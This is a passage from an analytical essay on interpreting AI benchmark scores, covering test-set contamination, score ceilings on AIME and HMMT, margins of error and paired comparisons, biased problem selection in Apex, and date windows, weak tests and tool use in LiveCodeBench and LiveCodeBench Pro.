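If a model has memorised 12 typical problems, its score rises by 36 points at the smallest token budget but only 12 at the largest. It scores 46% with 1,000 tokens, a score that would take about 12,000 tokens without the leak. The model therefore looks far more efficient than it is, and extra thinking looks less useful. Memorising the nine hardest problems instead raises the whole curve by 30 points without changing its slope, so it looks like an ordinary curve for a stronger model.

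The form of the leak should matter too. A model that has learned only the final answers can give them immediately. Wang and colleagues' models trained on long worked solutions, and a model that reproduces one of those needs many tokens to reach the answer, so a tight token limit would cut it off like any other model. Models may also recall longer solutions less reliably. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026), which trained small models on data that included the MATH test set, found that the benefit of a leak depends on the length of the solution and on how randomly the model samples tokens.

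*The Price of Thinking* provides the most direct evidence of instant recall. In early tests, Anthropic's Sonnet model at low effort answered two AIME 2025 problems correctly in about 10 tokens each, too few to contain any hidden reasoning. It used 755 and 1,627 tokens on the problems in the same positions in the 2026 exam. The paper treats this as a sign of possible recall and does not claim this proves AIME 2026 is clean. The comparison covers only two problems from each year, so the 2025 pair may just have been easier.

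Other differences between old and new exams are harder to interpret. *DoubtLess* (2026), a study of ways to shorten reasoning, reports that 3% of runs on AIME 2024 and 13% on AIME 2025 reached a cap of 32,768 tokens. Memorised answers to the 2024 problems could explain the gap, but so could a harder exam in 2025. Only 4% of runs reached the cap on HMMT February 2025, which is about as new as AIME 2025, so a recent exam does not necessarily produce long runs.

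In *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early-Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence*, Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on 200 AIME problems from 1983 to 2024 and on the 30 from 2025. The model scored 58.5% on the older problems and 36.7% on the newer ones. When it was still reasoning at the limit of 10,000 tokens, it had the right answer 6.6% of the time on the older problems and never on the newer ones. The researchers suspect the model partly remembered some of the older answers.

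That evidence is weak. Only 19 runs on the 2025 problems reached the limit, and if the true success rate were 6.6%, all 19 would fail about 27% of the time. The software also accepted the last number in a text when it found no clearly marked answer, so a model could get credit for a correct number it had not finished checking.

A flat curve does not prove memorisation. In the same study, the model reached at least 95% of its full score on samples of 200 problems each from GSM8K and MATH-500 when limited to 256 tokens of thinking. Leaked answers would produce this shape, but so would easy problems. The limit also applied only to the thinking, so the model could have continued working in its answer.

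Researchers can avoid much of this uncertainty by testing models older than the exam. *Certainty-Guided Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) measured accuracy on AIME 2025 at thinking budgets from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens, using only models with training cutoffs before the exam. To look for memorisation in a newer model, a tester could draw the model's curves on an old exam and on one held after the model's release. If the model has memorised a typical mix of the old problems, the gap between the curves should be widest at small budgets. A difference in difficulty between the exams could also separate the curves, so the tester would need students' results or older models to adjust for it.

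## HMMT 2026 and Apex: small tests and scores near the ceiling

A test cannot distinguish between two models that both solve nearly everything on it, even if no problems have leaked. When Balunovic and colleagues ran GPT-4o and other models from before September 2024 on HMMT February 2025, none reached 10%. About a year later, GPT-5 scored 88.3% on the same contest and 95.0% on AIME 2025, and the team warned that such contests might be saturated as early as 2026.

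In May 2026, *Beyond Benchmarks* reported that GPT-5.5 scored 97% on both AIME 2026 and HMMT February 2026. With four attempts per problem, that is about four wrong answers out of 120 on AIME and four out of 132 on HMMT. MathArena's team judged that the two contests could no longer distinguish frontier models.

Scores have since moved even closer to the maximum. In November 2026, the *Beam Model Technical Report* listed AIME 2026 scores of 99.2% for GLM 5.2, 97.7% for Beam and 97.1% for Inkling. The other five models in its table have scores on harder tests but none on AIME, so developers may be losing interest in reporting it. Beam came out after the exam, so leaked problems may also have raised its score.

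The contests remain useful for smaller models and for measuring the effect of a new method. A model that scores 40% has plenty of room to improve, and a well-known test makes the result easy to compare with earlier work. *USA*, for example, used all 33 problems from HMMT February 2026 to test a training method. Shen and colleagues made a larger test by combining their 135 AIME problems with 60 from HMMT's February and November rounds in 2025.

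### How a ceiling flattens a curve

Suppose every tenfold increase in compute triples a model's odds of solving a problem. The odds start at one to nine on a hard test and nine to one on an easy test.

| Compute | Hard test | Easy test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% |
| 10 | 25% | 96.4% |
| 100 | 50% | 98.8% |
| 1,000 | 75% | 99.6% |

The model improves by the same factor at every step in both columns. On the hard test it gains 15, 25 and 25 points. On the easy test it gains 6.4, 2.4 and 0.8 points, so a reader who saw only that curve might think extra compute had almost stopped helping. On a 30-problem exam, that last 0.8-point gain is about a quarter of a problem.

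Plotting the error rate on a logarithmic axis would make the improvement visible again, since errors fall by about two-thirds at each step. But a short exam produces too few errors to measure that drop. At 98.8% accuracy, four attempts at each of 30 problems give only one or two wrong answers.

Gaps between models shrink in the same way. Grok 4 Fast led Gemini 2.5 Pro by 3.3 points, or one problem, on AIME 2025 and by 27.5 points on CMIMC 2025, a harder contest. In the Beam table, GLM 5.2 leads Inkling by 2.1 points on AIME 2026 and by 15.5 points on CritPt, a test of research-level physics.

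The same happens with a harness, software that organises a model's work over many steps. The *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) compares the AutoFyn harness with each model provider's own coding agent on the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, which is scored out of 42. AutoFyn raised GLM 5.2's score from 20.7 to 32.0 and GPT-5.6 Sol's by 2.0 points. Claude Fable 5 earned full marks with both, so its score could not show whether AutoFyn helped.

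Harder tests leave room for such gains. In October 2026, First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, reported that GPT-6 Astra solved seven of ten problems for $36, while ProofCouncil, a harness built on the same model, solved nine for $1,888. Ten problems are too few for a reliable comparison, but on a test where the model alone scored 97%, a harness could add at most three points.

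MathArena's team compared four harnesses for Gemini 3 Flash at different amounts of compute. It used research questions and two sets of harder contest problems, Apex and Apex Shortlist, rather than AIME and HMMT. Recursive Self-Aggregation gained the most, while two of the others improved modestly and levelled off sooner. ZAYA1-8B's largest gain from extra compute was on Apex Shortlist.

An easy test can also hide a mistake in the test setup. MathArena reproduced Claude Opus 4.6's nearly perfect score on AIME 2026, but the model did poorly on Apex Shortlist, where it often hit its token limit. MathArena eventually found that it had to use an outdated setting that the provider's software warned against. With that setting, the model rarely hit the limit and scored considerably higher.

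### Two margins of error for one score

One AIME problem is worth 3.3 points and one HMMT 2026 problem 3.0. MathArena calculates its 95% margin of error with the usual formula for a percentage:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the score and n is the number of independent results. For a score of 90% on 30 problems with four attempts each, the margin is 5.4 points if all 120 answers count as independent and 10.7 points if only the 30 problems do.

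Balunovic and colleagues report 91.25% ± 2.4 for GPT-5 over four contests. They define n in the margin-of-error formula as the number of questions, but using the 130 questions would give a margin of 4.9. The printed 2.4 matches an n of 520, the number of answers. *Beyond Benchmarks* correctly defines n as the number of solutions.

The right margin of error depends on the question. If a reader wants to know how well GPT-5 does on these 130 problems, the only uncertainty is luck in its attempts, and more attempts reduce it. Estimating how well it would do on new problems of the same kind, such as next year's contests, adds uncertainty from which problems happened to be on the test. For that estimate, four answers to one problem are much less informative than single answers to four different problems.

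Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the uncertainty in scores both for new problems and for reruns of the same problems. They ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent LeetCode problems, with two different prompts. On average, a model either passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. For the median model, the margin of error that treats all answers as independent was about half as wide as it should be for new problems and about twice as wide as it should be for reruns.

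Their calculation uses a correlation, ρ, between attempts at the same problem. It is 1 if all attempts at a problem always succeed or fail together, and 0 if they agree no more than attempts at different problems do. For N problems with k attempts each, the two margins are:

- same problems: 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)(1 − ρ) / (kN))
- new problems: 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)(1 + (k − 1)ρ) / (kN))

The median correlation in the study was 0.744. The table applies it to a model that scores 90% on 30 problems.

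| Attempts per problem | Margin if all answers were independent | Margin for the same 30 problems | Margin for new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.7 | 5.4 | 10.7 |
| 4 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 9.6 |
| 16 | 2.7 | 1.4 | 9.4 |
| 64 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 9.3 |

With 64 attempts per problem, a tester can measure the model's score on this exam to within one point but can predict its score on similar problems only to within about nine points. The same calculation gives GPT-5 a margin of error of 1.2 points on the same 130 problems and 4.4 points on new ones, instead of 2.4.

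These figures use a correlation from a programming test in which the models' output had little randomness. Models are usually run with more randomness on contest mathematics, which would lower the correlation and make extra attempts more valuable. Even then, extra attempts cannot remove the uncertainty from having only 30 problems.

MathArena's own checks cover only the same-problems margin. Balunovic and colleagues collected 100 solutions to each HMMT problem from each of four models. They split these into 25 scores per model, each based on four solutions per problem. The scores were close together, but all 25 came from the same exam. For *Beyond Benchmarks*, the team simulated 1,000 reruns of each test, again with the problems fixed, and found that the 95% margin contained the true score 96% of the time. The simulation took each problem's success rate from a fitted formula, which may produce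 fewer problems that a model always or never solves than real models do. That could explain why the margin looked about right in the simulation but twice as wide as it should be to Zhou and colleagues.

The formula is unreliable for scores near 100%. At 97% on 30 problems, it gives a margin of 6.1 points, so the range extends to an impossible 103%. At 100%, it gives a margin of zero, although a model that solves 90% of such problems would get all 30 right about 4% of the time. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against margins of this type for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions.

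Pooling several contests helps, but perhaps by less than the number of problems suggests. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) studied tests whose problems come in related groups. A small model's score on 100 grade-school problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across selections when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems were ten versions each of ten templates.

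Contest problems are much less alike than versions of one template. Qiu's other test may be a closer comparison. In that test, programming tasks from the same software project had a correlation of only 0.037. If 30 problems from one year's AIME were correlated that weakly, the margin of error would still be about 1.4 times as wide as for 30 unrelated problems.

### Comparing two models on the same problems

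When two models take the same test, a hard set of problems lowers both scores, so much of the luck in choosing the problems cancels out. A paired comparison uses this by comparing the models' results on each problem.

Suppose model A solves 117 of 130 problems and model B solves 107, with one attempt per problem. The gap is 7.7 points, but if the scores are treated as independent, it would need to be 8.3 points to be significant at the usual 5% level. A paired comparison counts only the problems that exactly one model solved. If A solved 15 problems that B missed, and B solved 5 that A missed, two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time. If A solved everything B did and ten more, the figure would be 0.2%. The total scores are the same in both cases, so a reader needs the results for each problem to know which case applies.

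Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that models with similar scores tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, which makes pairing effective. For two models near 50% on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang calculates how far apart their scores must be to reach the 5% level:

| Comparison | Difference needed |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, one attempt | 11 points |
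| Unpaired, averaged over many attempts | 8 points |
| Paired, one attempt | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over many attempts | 2–4 points |

Repeated attempts help more in a paired comparison than they did with the margin on a single score. Zhou and colleagues found that even unlimited repetition would narrow the median model's margin for new problems by only 14%, because most of that uncertainty came from the choice of problems. Pairing removes much of that uncertainty, so luck in the attempts makes up a larger share of what remains, and averaging over attempts reduces the effect of that luck. Wang's results also include more random output than Zhou's.

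Balunovic and colleagues rank models with a paired test, which randomly swaps two models' results on individual problems and checks how often the gap between their scores is at least as large as the real one. When results are averaged over the four contests, GPT-5 could rank anywhere from first to fourth, and GPT-OSS-120B anywhere from first to seventh. Zhou and colleagues could not separate 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs on their leaderboard, even with paired comparisons.

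Pairing helps little near the ceiling because the models differ on so few problems. If one model gets all 30 AIME problems right and another gets 29, the comparison depends on one problem. With one attempt per problem, a perfect score is significantly better at the 5% level only if the other model missed at least six problems, scoring 80% or lower. So even a perfect score on AIME 2026 could not show that a future model is better than GPT-5.5 at solving such problems.

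Many more attempts could show that one model is more reliable than another on the one or two problems that separate their scores, but not whether the difference carries over to other problems. They also cannot correct a wrong answer key or remove the effect of a leak.

### How MathArena chose the Apex problems

In August 2025 MathArena's team built a harder test from that year's contests. The team looked for problems that the best models seemed unlikely to solve, and turned some proof problems into questions with a short answer. It then gave Grok 4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GLM 4.5 four attempts each at every candidate problem.

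According to the appendix of *Beyond Benchmarks*, a problem went into Apex if all 16 attempts failed, and into Apex Shortlist if some failed and others succeeded. Apex has 12 problems and the Shortlist has 48. The main text describes a stricter rule for the Shortlist, under which at least one model had to fail the problem completely. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), which uses both sets to test a new model, says that the models of the time scored roughly 50% on the Shortlist.

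Choosing problems this way puts the four models at a disadvantage. Suppose five equally good models each solve a random half of the candidates, and the team uses four of them to select the problems. All four fail on one candidate in 16, and those problems become the test. The four score zero on it, while the fifth solves half. Real models tend to fail on the same problems, so the actual bias is smaller, but it still works against the four.

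Some of the zeros are also bad luck. If each of the four models had a 5% chance per attempt of solving a problem, there would still be a 44% chance that all 16 attempts failed. The same models would therefore probably score above zero on new attempts, even without any improvement. An Apex chart is unfair to GPT-5 if it compares GPT-5 with a model from the same period that was not used to select the problems. Comparisons among later models are fairer, although a successor to one of the four may have inherited some of its weaknesses.

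Selecting problems that no model can solve also selects faulty ones. Suppose that among 500 candidates, ten have a wrong official answer and ten are too hard for every model. Only 2% of the candidates are faulty, but they make up half of the problems that every model fails. Similarly, Apex had 24 problems at a late stage, and a closer check found faults in half of them. If one faulty problem had stayed in the final set of 12, a perfect model would have scored at most 91.7%, and its curve would have levelled off there.

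By May 2026 the top scores were 80% on Apex and 94% on Apex Shortlist. Each Apex problem is worth 8.3 points, and the margin of error based on the number of problems is about 23 points for a score of 80%, so Apex can show large improvements but cannot rank similar models. Each Shortlist problem is worth 2.1 points, and the margin is about 7 points. Nine months after the Shortlist was built, the best model was only about three problems short of a perfect score on it.

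### Unreliable solving and inability

A model that scores 70% may solve every problem 70% of the time, or it may always solve 70% of the problems and never the rest. More compute is likely to help the first model, for example through voting, while the second may need a better method or more training.

Epoch AI looked for this difference in MathArena's 2025 results by rating contest problems on a ten-point difficulty scale. It gave the last two problems of each AIME exam a 6. GPT-5 scored 69% on the four such problems from 2025, but solved each at least once in four attempts. On the 15 problems in the harder half of HMMT, it scored 78% and solved all but one at least once. Other models, including the smaller GPT-5-mini, solved that one. Epoch AI concludes that GPT-5 was able to solve the four AIME problems but did not do so reliably.

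Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities*, which xAI paid for, supports the same conclusion. Models had solved all but four of the 105 problems from AIME, HMMT and a practice version of AIME at least once. Grok 4 raised the best average score from 85% to 88%, mainly by carrying out long calculations more reliably.

One of the four unsolved problems, the last on an AIME 2025 exam, was to count the triples of numbers whose cubes add up to a multiple of 3⁷. GPT-5 later solved it without tools at least once in four attempts. A short Python program makes the problem easy, so Epoch AI advises readers to disregard AIME and HMMT scores from models that could run code. Such scores reach the ceiling sooner and do not measure the same skill.

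The evidence that models could not solve a problem was stronger for problems rated 9, the hardest in the olympiads. No model solved either of the two from 2025. Epoch AI then gave Google's public Deep Think model two problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, rated 8 and 9, and it failed both in all ten attempts. A model that solved a problem a quarter of the time would fail ten times in a row about 6% of the time, so ten failures make frequent success unlikely but don't rule out occasional success.

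A year later, the AutoFyn tests gave a clearer case. AutoFyn raised the scores of every model that had room to improve, but the weaker models did not solve Problem 3 of the 2026 olympiad in any of their 18 runs, with either harness. Claude Fable 5 solved it with both, so the problem was solvable.

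## LiveCodeBench: one name for many test sets

New AIME problems appear once a year, but programming websites hold contests every week. Jain and colleagues built LiveCodeBench to use this steady supply of new problems. They recorded the date of each contest so testers can leave out every problem older than a model's training cutoff. Jain and colleagues use the model's release date if its developer has not published a cutoff.

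Of the 511 problems in the paper, 267 come from AtCoder, 235 from LeetCode and only 9 from Codeforces. The AtCoder problems all came from beginner contests. The team left out the hardest ones because the models of early 2024 solved so few hard problems that their scores would have looked alike.

### Scores before and after the cutoff

Jain and colleagues plotted scores month by month. A 33-billion-parameter base model from DeepSeek solved about 60% of the LeetCode problems from May 2023 and almost none from September 2023, the month they give for the model's release. GPT-4o's score also dropped on LeetCode problems published after its cutoff in autumn 2023. Codestral, a programming model from Mistral, scored 36.5% on problems up to January 2024 and 28.3% on later ones.

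LeetCode supplied only about 18 problems a month, so each monthly score is rough. Chance could explain Codestral's 8-point drop, but not a fall from 60% to almost nothing. Harder problems are not the main cause either, because GPT-4-Turbo and the Claude 3 models showed no such drop over the same months. The drops were mostly on LeetCode problems, while scores on AtCoder problems stayed fairly steady.

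The evidence for later models is less clear. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) notes that later contests in LiveCodeBench are harder, so a score can fall after a model's cutoff without any leak. The paper therefore compares each model's fall with that of models whose cutoffs lie outside the period. DeepSeek-V3-0324, with a cutoff in July 2024, fell 5.1 points more than the comparison models, which was within the margin of error. This excess was larger at two dates in spring 2024 when nothing should have changed. The paper does not claim to have detected a leak. One possible reason is that contest solutions spread online gradually, so a leak would not cause a sharp drop.

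### The same label, different dates

Anyone running LiveCodeBench can choose a window of contest dates. The *live code bench* guide for EvalScope, a program that runs the test, lists settings for the first and last date. *Open Thoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for two separate windows, *AM-Thinking-v1* (Ji, Tian and colleagues, 2025) uses a third, and *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) and *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) use two more.

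| Source | Label | Contest dates | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | – | May 2023 to May 2024 | 511 |
| Guha and colleagues | – | June 2024 to January 2025 | – |
| Ji and colleagues | v5 | October 2024 to February 2025 | – |
| *Nemotron-Cascade 2* | v6 | August 2024 to May 2025 | 454 |
| *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* | – | May 2023 to April 2025 | 1,055 |

The same LiveCodeBench version number can refer to different sets of problems. In the project's own numbering, each release includes all earlier problems, so v6 means the full set of 1,055. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* uses the same label for a set less than half that size. The main chart in *Expert-Space Exploration in MoE Reinforcement Learning* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is labeled only "LiveCodeBench v6", which doesn't identify the set used.

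Guha and colleagues ran the same nine models on the older and newer windows, and all nine scored lower on the newer one, by 7 to 20 points. Three of them show the pattern:

| Model | May 2023 to May 2024 | June 2024 to January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Nano-8B | 68.0% | 50.9% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 64.5% | 51.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 48.7% | 34.5% |

OpenThinker3-7B leads the DeepSeek model by 16 points on the older problems and 17 on the newer ones. A chart that used OpenThinker3's score on the newer problems and DeepSeek's on the older ones would show a lead of 3 points. The order of the first two models also reverses between the older and newer problems, although the gap on the newer ones is less than a point.

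Plotting results from different test windows together can distort both axes of a compute chart. Harder problems lower accuracy and usually lead to longer answers, so the point for a model tested on a later, harder window moves down and to the right. The model then looks less accurate and less efficient than one tested on easier problems.

Scores also become less informative with age. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* used each month's LiveCodeBench results to predict models' scores in a later month. With related models grouped into 20 families, the average error was 8 points for adjacent months and 19 points for months a year apart.

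### No new problems since April 2025

LiveCodeBench is no longer continuously updated. According to the wiki systems-analysis.ru, v6 was still the latest public release in July 2026, and its newest problems date from April 2025.

A model released in November 2026 therefore came out 19 months after the newest problem in v6, and no choice of dates gives it a clean test. The newest window is still useful for models with earlier training cutoffs, such as small open models that researchers use to test a training method. For a current model, a low score is more informative than a high one, as with AIME 2025.

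Vals AI (2026), a company that runs its own tests, archived its LiveCodeBench leaderboard because scores had saturated. When the page was last updated in September, Claude Fable 5.1 led with 90.5%, and 36 of the 143 entries scored above 85%. GPT-5 Mini was 4 points behind the leader. If nearly all the tokens counted were output, GPT-5 Mini cost a little over 1 cent per problem at the listed prices, and Claude Fable 5.1 cost about 29 cents.

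Vals AI reports that models are near-perfect on the easy problems but do much worse on the hard ones, so a chart of the hard problems alone would separate models better than the overall score does. Some low scores on the leaderboard may reflect the test's setup. GLM 5.2, which scored 99.2% on AIME 2026, scored 69.5% on LiveCodeBench, 13 points below the older GLM 4.7. It also wrote more tokens per problem than any other listed model, so it may have hit a length limit.

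*BenchEvolver* (2026) tries to restore some difficulty by turning solved problems into harder ones. Its LiveCodeBench-Plus combines 64 of these with 27 difficult originals. It includes only problems on which eight strong models had a combined success rate between 5% and 75%. As with Apex, choosing problems based on certain models' failures puts those models at a disadvantage. The 27 originals also keep their old release dates.

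### Hidden tests and time limits

A program that passes every test may still contain a bug, whereas an AIME answer is either right or wrong. If the bug affects one in 20 random inputs, a set of 17 random tests, the average per problem in LiveCodeBench, would miss it 42% of the time. Contest organisers reduce this risk by choosing inputs likely to expose bugs. For some recent LeetCode problems, Jain and colleagues supplemented their generated tests with inputs on which LeetCode's grader had rejected a program.

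Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *LiveCodeBench Pro*, criticise LiveCodeBench's tests as weak enough to accept wrong programs, though they do not measure how often this happens. Weak tests also affected HumanEval, an older set of short programming problems. Jain and colleagues note that some HumanEval scores fell by up to 8% when other researchers added tests.

Weak tests inflate scores more when a model gets many attempts. Suppose a model cannot solve a problem, but each wrong program it writes has a 2% chance of passing the tests. Its pass@1 on that problem is 2%, and its pass@100 is 87%. Grading errors can therefore account for part of the rise in a pass@k curve. Tests can also reject correct programs, as Brown and colleagues found on CodeContests, which would keep even a perfect model below 100%.

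To pass a test, a program must be fast as well as correct. To find the two closest values among 200,000 numbers, a program could compare all 20 billion pairs, or it could sort the numbers first, which takes a few million steps. Both methods give the right answer, but only the second will finish within EvalScope's default limit of 6 seconds per test.

The time limit makes the score depend on the computer and the programming language. A program that finishes in time on a fast machine can time out on a busy one. LiveCodeBench accepts only Python (Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues, *Multi-LCB*, 2026), while Zheng and colleagues ask for C++, which usually runs much faster. The same algorithm could therefore pass in C++ and time out in Python.

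### Running code before submitting

LiveCodeBench problems come with a few sample inputs and outputs. *You Don't Need Public Tests to Generate Correct Code* (2026) notes that these appear both in the problem statement and as tests that software can run. A system can therefore write several programs, discard those that fail the samples and submit one of the rest. The resulting score measures more than the model's ability to write a correct program unaided, though the practice is fair because human contestants do much the same.

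Zheng and colleagues compared 125 rejected programs from OpenAI's o3-mini with 125 from human programmers of similar skill. The o3-mini set had 45 more programs that failed even the sample tests. The model could not run its code, and running each of those programs once on the samples would have exposed the error.

A model that can run code can also fix programs that do not compile. It can write a slow but simple solution and compare its output with the fast one's on thousands of small inputs, which often reveals bugs the samples miss. Zhong and colleagues tested small models that call tools while they reason, and labeled the results only "LiveCodeBench". The best 1.7-billion-parameter version scored 40.6%, which is not comparable to the score of a model that only writes text.

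Suppose a system writes eight programs of 10,000 tokens each and runs each one on three sample tests. It then rewrites the two most promising programs, using 5,000 tokens each, runs those on the same tests and submits the better one. The score is still pass@1 because the system submits only one program to the hidden tests. But the system has written 90,000 tokens, nine times as many as a single attempt, and run code 30 times. A fair token count includes the discarded programs, any tests the model writes and the error messages it reads. Running the code uses processor time instead of tokens, so it should be reported separately or included in a total in dollars.

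A score that includes retries after a failed hidden test is not an ordinary pass@1 and needs a different label, because the model has used feedback from the grader to find the answer. LiveCodeBench has a separate task of this kind, in which a model sees the error or the failed test and gets one chance to repair its program. On medium problems, the repair raised GPT-4-Turbo's score from 24.5% to 36.9% and Gemini Pro's from 8.5% to 9.4%.

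Each review by a second model adds a model call, more tokens and more delay, so *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) reports cost and delay alongside the pass rate. The paper also counts how many programs the review fixed and how many it broke.

*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of methods for improving AI-written code, compares several methods with best-of-n selection at equal budgets of 4, 8 or 16 model calls. On measures of code quality and security that the selector did not use, best-of-n matched or beat planning, self-correction and a reviewing model in at least 13 of 16 comparisons. Much of the improvement these methods had shown over a single attempt came from the extra calls. None of the methods made a clear difference to correctness on recent contest problems.

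### LiveCodeBench Pro

LiveCodeBench Pro, which Zheng and colleagues built with programming olympiad medalists, is a separate test from LiveCodeBench despite its name. Its first version had 584 problems dated up to April 2025, from Codeforces and from university and school olympiads. The team left out LeetCode problems because it considered them too easy and too likely to have leaked.

The tests are stronger than LiveCodeBench's. Before a Codeforces contest, experienced testers write flawed programs and check that the tests reject them. Participants can also submit inputs meant to break other people's programs, and those that succeed are added to the final tests. The team copies problems while a contest is running, before solutions appear online. This guards against contamination only if someone tests the model soon afterwards, because solutions are public within hours or days.

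Codeforces gives every problem and contestant a rating, and a contestant has a 50% chance of solving a problem with the same rating. For a model rated r and a problem rated d, the formula is:

chance of solving = 1 / (1 + 10^((d − r)/400))

Easy problems are rated up to 2000, medium ones up to 3000 and hard ones above that. These are results from the first tests, with one attempt and no tools:

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Rating | Tokens per problem | Cost per problem |
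|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini-high | 83.1% | 53.5% | 0% | 2116 | 23,819 | $0.105 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.4% | 25.4% | 0% | 1992 | 29,879 | $0.299 |
| o3-mini | 77.5% | 16.9% | 0% | 1777 | 18,230 | $0.080 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 56.3% | 9.9% | 0% | 1442 | 16,716 | $0.037 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 28.2% | 5.6% | 0% | 1006 | 2,662 | $0.004 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, max reasoning | 36.6% | 1.4% | 0% | 992 | 19,075 | $0.286 |

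The table lists tokens and cost beside each score, which is rare for coding results. GPT-4.1 mini, which does not reason at length, got about the same rating as Claude 3.7 Sonnet while using a seventh of the tokens and costing less than a sixtieth as much.

The percentages seem to be based on far fewer than 584 problems. Every easy and medium score is a multiple of 1/71, so each of those groups probably had 71 problems. That would give o4-mini-high's 53.5% a margin of error of about 12 points. The zeros on hard problems are expected, since a model rated 2116 has only a 0.6% chance of solving a problem rated 3000.

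DeepSeek-R1's rating in combinatorics was nearly 1,400 points higher than that of DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without reasoning, but the gain in game theory was small. How much extra thinking helps on a coding test therefore depends on the test's mix of topics.

Retries and tools explain much of the gap between these ratings and those that developers advertise. OpenAI reported 2719 for o4-mini with a terminal and several attempts. Zheng and colleagues measured 1793 at medium effort with one attempt and 2334 with ten. They attribute the remaining 400 points or so mostly to tools. Some of those points could instead come from higher effort, because o4-mini scored 323 points more at high effort than at medium with one attempt.

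Even these ratings, which adjust for difficulty, depend on the date window. On the most recent contests in the study, o4-mini-high fell from a peak above 2300 to about 1900, and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell to about 1400. Zheng and colleagues suspect that contest authors had begun to write problems that are hard for AI models, to discourage cheating. Leaked solutions to the earlier contests could also explain the drop.

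Scores have since risen well above the first results. Codesota's *LiveCodeBench Pro*, a page that collects published scores, lists GPT-5 at 2176, Gemini 3 Pro at 2439 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2887. By the formula, a model rated 2887 would solve about a third of problems rated 3000, so the best models should now solve some of the hard group. However, these ratings may come from different sets of contests. *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, for example, reports separate results for two periods of 2025, which contain 166 and 167 problems. The later period ends in July 2025, so neither gives a clean test of a model from late 2026.

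### Reading "70.3 on LiveCodeBench"

The summary of *AM-Thinking-v1* gives a score of 70.3 on LiveCodeBench. To interpret that number, a reader needs to know the date window of the problems, how many attempts the model made, how many tokens it used and which tools it had.

The test window runs from October 2024 to February 2025. LiveCodeBench has averaged 44 problems a month, so the window probably contains about 220, which gives a margin of error of roughly 6 points when the score is used to estimate accuracy on new problems of the same kind. The dates matter even more than usual here because Ji and colleagues list LiveCodeBench among the sources of their training problems. They removed training problems that resembled the test problems, but an older window could include problems the model had trained on.

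**Attempts.** The score averages 16 attempts per problem, so it estimates what a user would get from one.

Each attempt could use up to 48,000 tokens. This limit doesn't show how many tokens were actually used, so the score can't be placed exactly on a chart of tokens used.

Ji and colleagues ran programs in a sandbox to grade attempts during training. This doesn't mean the model could run code during the test, which a reader should check before comparing the score with another.

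The last step is to find rivals tested under the same conditions. Ji and colleagues list several for their window, and Vals AI has scores for models with the same names on v6:

| Model | Ji and colleagues, v5 window | Vals AI, v6 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 70.7% | 70.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.4% | 79.2% |
| o3-mini | 66.3% | 71.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 64.3% | 70.2% |
| o1 | 63.9% | 50.3% |

AM-Thinking-v1 leads DeepSeek-R1 by 6 points when both are tested on the same date window, but its 70.3% is about equal to Vals AI's figure for DeepSeek-R1. Readers can't convert one column into the other, because three models score 5 to 9 points higher on v6, one scores the same and o1 scores 14 points lower. Different dates are unlikely to explain why only o1 dropped, so the two tests probably also differed in effort settings, model versions or software. Artificial Analysis' *LiveCodeBench Benchmark*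 lists Gemini 3 Pro at 91.7%, while Vals AI lists it at 86.4%, a difference as large as the gap between first and 35th place on Vals AI's leaderboard.
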